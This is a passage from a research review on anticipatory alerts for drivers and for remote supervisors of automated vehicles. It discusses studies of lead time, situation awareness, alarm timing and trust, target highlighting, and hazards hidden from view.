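An anticipatory alert comes before there is anything to do, so it is useful only if the supervisor goes on to find out what it is about. A collision warning is different because a driver can obey it by braking, without knowing what is ahead. A status display may contain the same information as an alert, but nothing about it changes at the moment when the supervisor should look, so a line of text on one tile can go unread for a minute while she is busy with another. An explanation comes too late to help with the event it explains, though it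 may correct her mental model before the next one.

### Borderline cases

Suppose an amber light comes on beside a tile whenever a car has stood still for ten seconds. Like a status display, the light shows something that has already happened, but it can also be an anticipatory alert. Say the queue will reach the junction 70 seconds after the car stopped, and the car needs 15 seconds to get around the van. The monitor then has to act within 55 seconds of the stop, so the light gives her 45 seconds of lead time. If the car has stopped on a tram line with a tram 12 seconds away, the same light leaves her two seconds at most and is no better than a late collision warning. If the car has stopped at a red traffic light, there is no problem to anticipate.

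A bar that shows how confident the software is in its plan is a status display. If a tone sounds when the bar falls below half, the tone is an alert, even though the bar already shows the same information.

A message such as "take control within ten seconds" combines an anticipatory alert with a takeover request, since the driver must act but still has time to look around. Similarly, in most experiments on lead time, a tone sounds several seconds before a hazard and the driver must take over. The results therefore show how long people need to become aware of a situation, but not how they behave when they are allowed to leave the automation in charge.

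Warnings about the supervisor's own attention are harder to classify. *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who glances at her phone at a red light. The glance may not justify a warning until the light turns green or her car creeps towards the one in front. A system that only checks whether her eyes are on the road would treat both moments alike. If the system warns her because she will soon need to watch the road, the warning is anticipatory, even if its text only tells her to look up.

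### The parts of lead time

Within the lead time, the supervisor has to notice the alert, look at the right place, understand what she sees, decide what to do, and act. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues that timed some of these steps after a takeover request. Drivers looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and scanned the mirrors after about 3 seconds, so they were ready to steer before they had checked whether there was room.

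A quick response is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) note in *Take over!* that average takeover times in urgent simulations can be as short as about one second, and they doubt that this gives drivers enough time to become aware of the situation. In a 2015 experiment that the earlier paper cites, few drivers with a lead time of two seconds got past a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.

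People also respond more slowly when a situation is not urgent. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control in noncritical situations, according to EE World, a trade publication. Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to allow for the whole range, since a lead time set at the median would be too short for half of drivers. Their range is probably a better guide to anticipatory alerts than the one-second responses, because an anticipatory alert comes before the situation is urgent.

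When a driver has to take the wheel, acting can be the longest part of the lead time. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research suggesting that a driver may take 20 or even 40 seconds to fully stabilise control of the car. A remote assistant who only has to approve a path needs much less time to act.

### Seven seconds and eight seconds

Lu, Happee and de Winter begin their 2020 paper by stating that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. That figure comes from the 2017 experiment, whose participants were not distracted. Thirty-four young drivers stared at a crosshair for five seconds and then watched an animated clip of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint, with four or six other cars around them. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each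 one as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster. The method resembles SAGAT but uses a drawing instead of questions.

How long people needed depended on what they had to know. They placed cars in the correct lane about as well after a 3-second clip as after any longer one. Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds in how well people judged the number of cars, or between 12 and 20 seconds in how well they judged the cars' positions. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, presumably because people must find the cars before they can watch how they move.

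Seven seconds is a rough estimate even for counting cars, and nine seconds would fit the results at least as well. Participants did hardly better after seven seconds than after three, but had improved further by nine seconds. The gain from seven to twenty seconds was moderate and narrowly missed the strict threshold for significance.

The 2020 experiment tested the objection that people may take in a scene faster when something in it threatens them. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car ahead braked to a standstill. The 32 participants first chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene. The hazard made no major difference to how well they rebuilt it, except in the one-second clips. At the end of those, 10 per cent were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there was none.

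Extra time improved participants' awareness of the road more than their decisions. They chose correctly in 75 to 80 per cent of the hazard clips whether they had watched for three seconds or nine. Lu and colleagues suspect this was because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end of each clip. Many people also chose correctly without being able to reconstruct the reason. Of those who correctly swerved right when the left lane was blocked, 31 per cent did not place a car in the left lane afterwards. Participants who misjudged speeds tended to make worse decisions, while errors in the number and position of cars showed no such relation. The correlation for speed was moderate (−0.43) and missed the paper's strict threshold, but it casts some doubt on the seven-second rule, because relative speed was the only thing people were still learning at 20 seconds.

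*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) measured awareness by tracking drivers' eyes to see whether they anticipated hazards. Drivers in a simulator worked on a task inside the car, sometimes for a minute or more, and were told not to look up. A tone then signalled them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. A control group that drove manually throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers given four seconds' notice. Drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to do as well as the control group.

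Lu's seven seconds and Samuel's eight are less comparable than they appear, because Lu's participants were already looking when the clip started, whereas Samuel's drivers had to hear the tone and look up first. Lu's participants also had to remember cars in plain view, while Samuel's drivers had to realise that something not yet visible might emerge. A glance at the right place does not prove that a driver understood the danger, but it is closer to what an anticipatory alert should achieve than counting cars is. Eight seconds therefore seems the better starting point for alert design, although Samuel's experiment tested only four intervals and the real minimum may lie between six and eight.

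### Why a remote supervisor may need longer

In both experiments, each participant had only one vehicle to think about. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot can run unattended for time N and then needs the supervisor's attention for time I, she can look after roughly 1 + N/I robots. With N at 60 seconds and I at 10, she can supervise seven. Cummings and colleagues added waiting time to the model. Waiting time includes the queue of earlier problems, the time the supervisor needs to regain awareness when she switches robots, and the time to take corrective action. If waiting adds ten seconds to each intervention, the number in this example falls from seven to four. In Cummings's results, it fell by 36 to 67 per cent.

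Lead time also runs down while the monitor finishes another task. Suppose tile five turns yellow while she is approving a path for car two, which will take her six more seconds. An alert with eight seconds of lead time then leaves her two seconds. She also joins the scene midway, and the driving experiments do not show how long she needs to catch up. Eight seconds is best treated as a minimum for a remote supervisor of moving vehicles, and a system could reasonably allow more when it detects that she is busy.

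### When the road is too short

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so eight seconds' notice is about 111 metres. If a parked van comes into view at 70 metres, even an alert at first sight comes only about five seconds before the car reaches the van. The car needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, so someone has to start braking within 3.9 seconds of the alert.

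A better detector working from the same view cannot provide the missing seconds. The alert must then rest on information that the supervisor's view does not contain. Another car in the fleet may have passed the van a minute ago, or the city may have announced roadworks. The information can also come from inside the machine, for instance if the planned route requires a lane change just where the van is standing. (The need is greater still for hazards that stay out of sight until they take effect.)

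The alternative is to slow down. At 30 km/h, a vehicle travels 67 metres in eight seconds, so a van that becomes visible at 70 metres is just far enough away. Slowing down delays passengers and other traffic, but it requires no forecast.

### Earliness and certainty

The earlier an alert comes, the more time the problem has to resolve itself. The van's driver may return, or the cyclist may turn off. If each second brings a 5 per cent chance that a conflict resolves itself, 90 per cent of conflicts flagged two seconds ahead will become events that need action, compared with 66 per cent at eight seconds and 36 per cent at twenty. Alerts for the other conflicts are unnecessary but not false, because the risk was real. Forecast errors also produce false alarms, which are especially troublesome when the event is rare.

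A longer forecast also produces more alerts at the same threshold. TriDrive, the system that Wang and colleagues built, divides the next five seconds into 25 steps. For each step it estimates the probability h that an event will begin, given that it has not begun yet. The probability that the event begins within K steps is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_K).

If h is 2 per cent at every step, this comes to 10 per cent for the next second and 40 per cent for the next five seconds. A system that alerts at 30 per cent would therefore sound with the five-second forecast but not with the one-second forecast. The longer forecast would let it catch more events in time, but in 60 per cent of cases like this one, no event would occur within the five seconds.

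A fair test of forecasts therefore fixes the number of alerts and counts how many events each method catches early. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared TriDrive's learned forecast with a simple time-to-collision rule, with each set to 20 alerts an hour. The rule divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which it is closing, so a 30-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives six seconds. The events were moments when driving conditions began to require action from an inattentive driver, such as sharp braking. The learned forecast caught 13.0% of them at least one second early, and the rule caught 12.9%.

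The rule had some advantage, because two of the six kinds of event were defined by time to collision. Even so, both methods missed about 87 per cent of the events or caught them less than a second ahead. For demands that lasted a while, a simple timer caught 20 percentage points more than a learned forecast. TriDrive is better at other predictions, such as whether a driver is about to steer, but it forecasts only five seconds ahead, so it could not give eight seconds' notice even if every forecast were right.

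Forecasts also did little to help the system decide when to warn. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on human ratings of whether a warning was warranted, using only the current state of driver, vehicle and road. Adding forecasts did not reliably improve it. When they replaced the forecasts with the true future, its score rose only from 0.712 to 0.731, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a difference within statistical error. This may be partly because the raters judged whether a warning was warranted at that moment, not whether someone would need several seconds to prepare.

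The version that Wang and colleagues tested on the road therefore used no forecasts. Fourteen people drove their own cars with TriDrive and with the driver monitor of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. On seven-point scales, they rated TriDrive's warnings 2.67 points higher than openpilot's for timeliness and 1.79 points higher for appropriateness, but also 1.17 points higher for annoyance. Some complained that TriDrive's warnings were frequent or loud. Seven preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot and three had no preference. At least in this small group, people found warnings timelier without any improvement in forecasting.

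### Early alarms and trust

Early alarms can lower confidence more than late ones. Bahodi and colleagues cite a driving experiment on skid warnings in which a higher rate of early alarms had this effect, possibly because drivers concluded that the system could not recognise real danger. The original study, *The effects of adverse condition warning system characteristics on driver performance* (Gupta, Bisantz and Singh, 2002), varied the alarm's sensitivity. The more sensitive alarm also sounded more often, so drivers may have lost trust because of the number of alarms rather than their timing.

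By contrast, in a 2004 simulator experiment, Abe and Richardson's *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, drivers received early, middle or late warnings of an imminent collision. They trusted the late warnings least and responded in better time to the early ones. These results are compatible with Gupta's if people mind early alarms mainly when no danger seems to follow. Christina Kass, in a thesis on unnecessary alarms, explains why a driver may see no need for an alarm. The warning system calculates the time to collision from measurements, while the driver also considers what she and other road users intend to do. She may, for example, expect the car ahead to turn off.

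Whether the monitor can see the reason for an alarm also matters. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (2007), Lees and Lee compared random alarms that drivers could not interpret with alarms in situations that only the algorithm judged hazardous, and found that the two kinds affected trust and compliance differently. An early alert about car five should therefore probably show her what prompted it, for instance by outlining the van.

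Drivers can come to depend on early alarms they trust. Abe and Richardson (2006), in *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, tested how drivers respond to false and missing alarms. Drivers accustomed to early alarms tended to respond to a false alarm, and they reacted late in a critical situation when the alarm was missing. Drivers accustomed to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm, and a missing alarm did not affect their response. In this experiment, early warnings increased both compliance and reliance, which helps only while the detector works.

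One way to reduce the trade-off is to give a non-urgent alert early and keep the urgent warning for later. Two experiments for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that a non-urgent message before a crash warning did not necessarily slow drivers' response to the warning. Drivers tended to react faster when the gap between the two was longer. The experiments also found some evidence that drivers respond less well when both signals use the same sense, so a yellow frame followed by a tone may work better than two tones.

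## What anticipatory alerts do to awareness of visible events

When the frame around tile five turns yellow, it doesn't help the supervisor until she looks up from what she is doing. Showing that anticipatory alerts improve awareness therefore requires evidence for each step from noticing the alert to acting on it.

| Link | Example with car five | How a researcher can test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
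| She notices the alert | She looks up when the frame turns yellow | Time until the first glance |
| Her attention goes to the right place | She looks at the van and the cyclist | Eye tracking |
| She understands what is there | She knows that the van is parked | Questions about the present |
| She projects what follows | She expects the queue to reach the junction | Questions about the future, or signs that she is getting ready |
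| She acts sooner | She approves a path while there is still room | Time of the action and the safety margin left |

As with a fast takeover, a good result at the last step does not prove that the middle steps succeeded. Someone who understands the scene perfectly may also see no reason to act.

The van is in plain view, so the frame gives the monitor no information she could not have found herself. It only gets her to look at the right tile sooner, and how much that helps depends on what she would otherwise have been looking at.

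### Asking drivers to watch the road

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a monitoring request, a signal that asks the driver to watch the road while the car keeps driving. Forty-one drivers in a Munich simulator used a tablet while the car drove itself. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, they heard a gong and the words "Please monitor", and a yellow eye appeared on the dashboard. If pedestrians were crossing, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, five seconds before a collision. If nobody was crossing, the car drove on and the eye disappeared. In another drive, the same people got only the takeover request, also five seconds before a collision.

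Drivers responded to the monitoring request by looking at the road. When the takeover request came, they reacted faster than in the other drive and had a longer time to collision. They also reported less workload and more trust. These results support the first two links and the last one. The experiment recorded eye movements, driving and opinions, so it shows much less about what the drivers understood.

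Some of the benefit may have come from the longer notice alone, because the drivers had twelve seconds' notice in one drive and five in the other. A takeover request at twelve seconds would have been a fairer comparison, but it would also have made people take the wheel at every empty crossing. The monitoring request can come early because it needs only a map and the car's position, so the car doesn't have to detect a pedestrian first.

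In a final drive, the monitoring request came as usual and there was a hazard at the crossing, but no takeover request followed. People responded later than when they got both requests, and some did not respond at all. Perhaps they looked at the road without grasping the danger, or perhaps they saw it and waited for the takeover request, which had come reliably until then. Lu and colleagues had worried about this because a 2018 road study by Victor and colleagues suggests that drivers may fail to act even after an alert and with their eyes on the road.

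Physical preparation may help drivers take over. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, a monitoring request required some drivers only to watch and others also to put their hands on the wheel. Those with their hands on the wheel took over faster, and fewer of them failed to intervene. In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues scored drivers' eyes, hands and feet from video and found that those who prepared more also took over better. Careful drivers may simply do both, but Gold's result also suggests that preparation helps.

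### Anticipating a conflict before it starts

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, a simulator study from Toronto by He, Kanaan and Donmez, comes closer to testing projection. In it, 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers used a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and could start a word-search task on a touchscreen whenever they liked. The experiment is the last of three in He's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (2020).

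Each driver met eight conflicts that an observant person could see coming. In one, a car in the right-hand lane closes in on a slow truck and may pull out in front of the participant. The shrinking gap is a cue, and the conflict begins when the car signals left. The average time from the first cue to the start of the conflict ranged from 10 to 37 seconds across the scenarios. The researchers counted it as anticipation if a driver had looked at one of the cues and used that time to slow down, speed up or get ready, for example by moving a foot towards the brake.

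A third of the drivers had a plain display that showed whether the automation was on. Another third saw bars on the road ahead that showed how hard the vehicle in front could brake before the cruise control could no longer handle it. They also got a takeover request when the cruise control could not handle the braking. The rest had the bars, the takeover requests and a small picture of the surrounding traffic, with conflicts and likely paths drawn in.

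Neither addition is strictly an anticipatory alert. The takeover request sounded only once the conflict had begun, and the traffic picture was a status display because it was always on. The study is still useful because it shows what kind of information lets people anticipate.

The odds that a driver anticipated a conflict were 2.6 times as high with the traffic picture as with the plain display. With only the bars and takeover requests, the odds were about a quarter of the plain-display odds. (If drivers with the plain display had anticipated 20 per cent of conflicts, these ratios would give 39 per cent with the traffic picture and 6 per cent with only the bars and requests.) None of the 16 drivers who had only the bars and requests acted before a conflict in any of their 128 scenarios, though a few prepared to. They were slower to look at the cues and spent less time on them, and unlike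 the other two groups, they did not reliably turn away from the word search when cues appeared.

Even so, the takeover requests made driving safer when a driver had to intervene. Drivers who had the bars and requests kept a longer minimum gap to the vehicle ahead than those with the plain display, and drivers who also had the traffic picture kept the longest. A dependable last-moment signal thus improved the intervention itself but weakened the steps leading up to it. The signal never failed in this simulator, so waiting for it did drivers little harm. In scenarios that the automation could handle alone, the group with only the bars and requests had the shortest gaps.

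Drivers with the traffic picture anticipated more than those with the plain display, but they did not look at the cues on the road significantly more. This suggests that the picture helped with understanding or projection more than with attention. However, the picture already showed the conflicts and likely paths, so a driver could have read the danger from it without working it out from the traffic.

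He and colleagues kept the display on throughout the Toronto study, so drivers could not have been reacting to its sudden appearance. In a 2016 experiment on ordinary driving by Stahl and colleagues, a similar display appeared only when the cues became visible, and drivers may have reacted to its appearance rather than its content. A conflict symbol that popped up within the Toronto display could still have worked as a signal.

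The drivers' opinions would have been a poor guide to the best design. Drivers anticipated least with the version that had bars and requests but no traffic picture, yet they found it more satisfying than the version with the picture. It also raised their trust in the automation more, by 1.6 points over the plain display on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.9 points for the version with the picture.

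### Several machines at once

The person monitoring seven tiles should benefit more than a driver from a signal that shows her where to look. Bahodi and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that followed planned paths across a map. They analysed data from 21 people, mostly students, who each supervised three robots in some runs and six in others. Every five seconds, a robot drifted off its path at a 15-degree angle. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either turned back by itself or stopped.

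Anyone looking at the right part of the map could see a robot drift. In half of the runs, an orange warning also appeared beside the robot's name in a list next to the map. The warning was an anticipatory alert for someone trying to prevent a stop, with six seconds of lead time.

With six robots, participants who had the warnings corrected a drifting robot about 2.1 seconds sooner, and the median number of stops fell from two per run to none. With three robots, they were about one second faster, but the number of stops did not change reliably. The warnings helped more when there were more robots to watch, but they raised scores only slightly. They added about 170 points, while a perfect two-and-a-half-minute run with six robots would have earned 9,000, at ten points per second for each robot on its path.

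These results cover noticing and acting, and interviews describe what happened in between. More than half of the participants said that when the warnings were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One participant started by watching the robots but soon found it much easier to watch for warning signs. Another attended to each warning immediately and lost sight of the other robots.

Bahodi and colleagues conclude that anticipatory alerts can make supervisors lose their overview. That is plausible, but they did not measure awareness, and only one participant clearly described losing track. The task also gave people little reason to keep an overview, because the list covered every robot and every kind of trouble that could occur. Watching the list would have been a bad strategy if something had happened that it had no symbol for, such as two robots heading for each other.

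Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself. A yellow frame around a video tile similarly puts the warning where the monitor needs to look, since looking at the frame also means looking at the street. Animating the frame may help her notice it. Bahodi and colleagues cite an air traffic control experiment by Imbert and colleagues in which an animated box caught people's attention without distracting them from their main task.

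### A signal that replaces looking

An alert can also convey what is ahead, so that people don't have to look. Pandey (2021) tested this in *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University thesis, with 134 students who played the phone game Fruit Ninja while sitting in front of a simulated self-driving car's view of the road. Half of them wore an armband with two vibrating motors. They had learned five vibration patterns, one each for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. The armband produced the matching pattern 25 seconds before the car reached the event.

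Students with the vibrating armband identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for those without it. Their game scores were no worse, and they did not find the vibrations disruptive. Over 16 minutes of driving, they looked up at the road 36 times, compared with 134 times for those without the armband.

Pandey concludes that vibration can maintain drivers' situation awareness while they do something else. The number of events identified is weak evidence for this, because the students could identify an upcoming event just by remembering what its vibration pattern meant. Students with the armband identified every event except roadworks reliably more often than the other students did, and the roadworks pattern was the hardest to recognise. In a pretest with the same kind of motor, people recognised it only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 93 per cent for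 the other four patterns.

Pandey's SAGAT questions about perception, comprehension and projection are a better test. Three levels and five events gave fifteen comparisons, and the armband had a reliable advantage in five of them. Only one of those advantages was in projection, for the closed road. Pandey suspects there were too few answers per question to detect more, which may be right.

The two groups also answered at different moments. The screen went blank 20 seconds before the event for the group with the armband, but only one second before the car reacted for the group without it. The armband group therefore had less chance to see the event for themselves, which makes their better scores stronger evidence that the armband conveyed information. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a signal helps people understand a scene in front of them.

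Looking up less often is a benefit for a passenger in a car that never needs her, but a risk for a supervisor. No alert pattern existed for a cyclist, a child or any other event beyond the five covered, and Pandey did not test how many of those events the students would have missed. Something similar happened in Toronto and Aalborg, where drivers who could count on a takeover request looked less at the traffic, and many supervisors with a list of warnings stopped watching the map.

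### What a marker takes away

In 1999, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull directly tested the downside of marking targets. People wearing a see-through helmet display searched a landscape for targets, and in some trials a cue showed where a target was. The cue helped them find the targets they expected, but it drew their attention away from unexpected ones in the scene. It drew less attention away when people read it from a hand-held display. By analogy, a yellow frame around tile five could make the person monitoring slower to see a pedestrian step out in front of car two.

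Later work on driving complicates the earlier findings. In the 2022 study *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues had 20 drivers watch a simulated car that stopped at city junctions. The junctions had about five road users in light traffic and about ten in dense traffic. At some junctions, red boxes appeared around pedestrians and blue boxes around cars that might cross its path. In a SAGAT freeze, the drivers then said where they had seen cars and pedestrians.

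Drivers located 60 per cent of the highlighted road users and 52 per cent of the same ones without highlighting, a difference that could easily be chance. The average hides differences between objects:

| Road user | Traffic | Effect of highlighting on awareness of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction | Light | Better |
| Car waiting at the far right | Light | Better |
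| Cars passing through the centre of the view | Dense | Worse |

Gao and colleagues suggest that a box helped drivers notice the pedestrian because the pedestrian was easy to overlook, while the cars in the centre were already conspicuous. The boxes on those cars may only have given busy drivers more to process. If this is right, designers should mark only what people tend to miss.

The result for the pedestrian is much firmer than the others. The study made sixteen comparisons (eight objects at two levels of traffic), and Gao and colleagues do not report correcting for this. The pedestrian result (p < 0.0001) would still be significant after a strict correction, but the results for the cars (p = 0.02) would not. Drivers also saw the boxes for only about one second before the freeze, so more time might have cleared up some of the confusion in dense traffic.

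Gao and colleagues found that highlighting an object may make people less aware of that same object. Their study does not show that highlighting makes people less aware of unmarked objects, because they scored only the objects that they highlighted at some junctions and not at others, and never scored the remaining road users separately. The 1999 experiments remain the more direct evidence that highlighting draws attention away from unmarked objects, but they concern soldiers' displays and still need repeating with supervisors of several machines.

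### Awareness or only a reaction

To find out whether the monitor has understood more or only responded to the yellow frame, a researcher has to ask about unmarked things too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the frame monitors correctly answer 60 per cent of questions about car five and 55 per cent of those about the other six cars. With the frame, they answer 90 per cent and 40 per cent correctly. A test that covers only car five would show a large improvement, but the average score over all seven cars falls from 56 to 47 per cent. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how likely the other cars are to need the monitor in the next few seconds.

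Researchers need to ask everyone about marked and unmarked cars at the same moment in the scene. When the frame appears for one group, the comparison group should also get a signal, such as a plain tone that doesn't show which tile to look at. If the frame works better than the tone, its advantage comes from showing monitors where to look. If the two work equally well, the monitors only needed a prompt to pay attention.

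A supervisor's behaviour can also show whether they understand the scene, provided that the same alert sometimes calls for different actions. For example, the frame could turn yellow for a parked van in some trials and for an ordinary queue in others. A supervisor who reacts only to the colour will approve a path around the obstacle in both cases, but one who has looked at the scene will approve it only for the van. The empty zebra crossings in the monitoring-request experiment served this purpose, since a driver who understood the scene had no reason to brake there.

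Finally, a few trials should contain a visible problem and no alert, to show whether people who have worked with an alert still look for themselves. These trials have to come late in the session, after people have had time to learn that the alert is dependable. The last drive in Munich came close to such a trial, but its drivers still got a request to watch the road.

### Who gains when the event is in plain view

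Distracted people have the most to gain from an alert because they would otherwise not be looking. In He's thesis, a second task made both novice and experienced drivers less likely to anticipate conflicts. The monitoring request got drivers to look up from their tablets and gave them time before they had to act. But the Toronto results suggest that expecting a later signal can also keep people at their other task. A distracted supervisor therefore needs an alert that directs her attention to the scene and shows her what to look for.

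Anticipatory alerts help people less when they are already watching. Gao's drivers had no second task and were told to keep monitoring, and highlighting did not reliably improve their overall score. Bahodi's supervisors were also attentive, but they had more robots than they could watch at once, and the benefit they got from the warnings roughly doubled when the number of robots doubled. For someone monitoring seven tiles, the number of things to watch may matter as much as whether she is distracted.

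Novices have had less practice in reading traffic, and Stahl's 2016 displays helped them anticipate conflicts in ordinary cars. In the Toronto experiment, novices with the traffic picture took fewer long looks at the word search than novices with either of the other displays. The experienced drivers took more long looks away than these novices did, yet kept longer gaps to the vehicle ahead. He and colleagues think the experienced drivers understood the picture faster. Each group had only eight people, so this explanation is tentative, but it fits the idea that an alert can show novices where to look without giving them the knowledge to interpret what they see.

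Experience with the machines may matter as well as driving experience. A trained supervisor might need only the frame, because she knows at a glance what a van with hazard lights and an empty driver's seat will do. She might also have a good routine for scanning her tiles, and frequent alerts could disrupt it. None of the five simulator experiments on drivers and robots described here recruited professional machine supervisors, so either effect could be larger.

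## Hazards out of sight and silent failures

A yellow frame around tile five helps because anyone who looks at the tile can see the van and the cyclist. If a child is hidden behind the van, the monitor may look at the right tile in good time, take in everything the camera shows and still have no reason to stop the car. The software in car five might also classify a child in plain view as part of the van. The monitor could then see the child without knowing that the car is about to drive as if she were not there.

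### Kinds of hidden event

Hidden events differ in what they leave for an alert to work with.

| Hidden event | Example with car five | What an alert can draw on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard behind an obstacle, with a clue | An empty pushchair stands beside the van, and a child is behind it | The clue, which the supervisor can see too |
| Hazard with no clue | A cyclist rides out of a gateway that a hedge hides from the camera | Information from another viewpoint |
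| Error inside the machine | The software has classified a visible child as part of the van | A check that does not repeat the error |

Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012) sorted hazards into three types, then tested drivers of varying experience on them in a simulator, in *Some hazards are more attractive than others*. Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) summarise the types in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*. A behavioural prediction hazard is a road user already in view whose next move the driver has to anticipate, such as the cyclist beside car five. An environmental prediction hazard stays hidden until it takes effect, so the driver has to infer it from the surroundings. A dividing and focusing attention hazard requires the driver to watch several possible sources before one of them becomes the hazard.

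The child behind the van is an environmental prediction hazard. Hazards that divide attention can be visible or hidden, and a person monitoring seven tiles has to divide attention all day. None of the three types covers errors inside a machine or hazards that appear without a clue. Srinivasan and colleagues added "sudden appearance" for hazards without a clue.

Whether a hazard has left a clue is partly a matter of judgement. Srinivasan and colleagues class a person who emerges from behind a parked car as a sudden appearance, whereas Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, count the parked car as the clue. An alert's value depends on how much the clue raises the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one parked vehicle in 10,000 hides someone about to step out, and that an empty pushchair beside the vehicle raises the chance to one in 100. An alert for every parked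 vehicle would be useless, but an alert for the pushchair might be worth having.

If the supervisor can see no sign of a hazard, the warning has to come from a source with a better view. *Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016) describes systems that combine a car's own sensors with data from other road users or from sensors mounted on traffic lights. Such a system can warn a driver of a cyclist behind a hedge, but the driver cannot check the warning because she can see only the hedge.

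### Marking the clue

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether marking a clue helps. Each of the 37 participants sat in a cockpit for driving shuttle buses remotely, with three large monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. They watched fifteen 30-second videos of real streets, nine of which contained a hazard. In three of these a visible person was about to cross, in three someone appeared without warning, and in three there was only a clue, such as a toy car between parked cars. Some videos had no markings, some had boxes around possible sources of danger, and some had both boxes and a warning sign.

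Overall, people identified the hazard correctly more often with boxes than without. When Srinivasan and colleagues looked at each hazard type separately, the improvement was reliable only for the clues (an effect of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, participants felt that boxes made the task easier when the person was visible or appeared suddenly, but not when there was only a clue.

A box may also draw attention to a clue without making its meaning clear. Six participants found the boxes around clues misleading, and seven did not regard an empty pushchair or parked bicycles as a possible danger. These seven had perceived the object but had not worked out that a child might be near it. A label such as "possible child" might help, although the experiment did not include one. A real system would also have to recognise that a toy on the road is a clue before it could draw a box around it.

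A supervisor who has been looking elsewhere needs time to find a clue. Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, showed experienced drivers thirteen animated clips, each with a latent hazard that never materialised. Some were road users who might have been hidden behind an obstacle. In half of the clips, a screen of words to read aloud interrupted the scene for five seconds. When the scene returned two seconds before the hazard could have developed, drivers looked at fewer latent hazards than in uninterrupted clips. There was no such reduction when it returned four or six seconds before.

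Those drivers had been away from the road for only five seconds and never had to take the wheel. In a simulator experiment with real takeover requests, 50 drivers played a game on a tablet until the request came. They looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards when they had four seconds to take over, and at 47 per cent when they had six. Four seconds seems to be enough after a short interruption but not after a period of automated driving. This is consistent with the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, in which drivers needed eight seconds.

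### Six failures without a warning

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when the software fails and no takeover request comes. They tested 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42 and familiar with driver assistance, in a simulator with a moving cabin. The experimenters had driven a city route beforehand, and the simulator replayed their recordings so that the car seemed to drive itself.

One group of drivers had no display. A second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had supposedly detected. A third saw a green line for the path planned for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for the stopping margin. A fourth saw both the boxes and the path. In each group, six drivers drove by day and six by night.

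Every driver met six failures. In three, the hazard was in view as it developed: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, trees and fences hid crossing traffic, an advertising board hid a pedestrian, and a parked vehicle hid another. The hazard or the clue to it came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead. On the displays, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both. Turning the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way counted as a takeover. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness (using SART), their trust, and how safe they had felt.

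| Comparison | Odds of a successful takeover | Time left at takeover | Self-rated awareness | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible rather than occluded hazard | About 9 times as high | 1.06 s more | Not reported | 8 points higher |
| Night rather than day | About one fifteenth | 0.59 s less | 0.25 points lower | 8 points lower |
| Boxes rather than no display | No significant direct effect | No significant direct effect | 0.61 points higher | No reliable difference |
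| Path rather than no display | No significant direct effect | No significant direct effect | No reliable difference | 16 points higher |
| Boxes and path rather than no display | No significant direct effect | No significant direct effect | No reliable difference | 21 points higher |

(Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and went up to 7. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91.)

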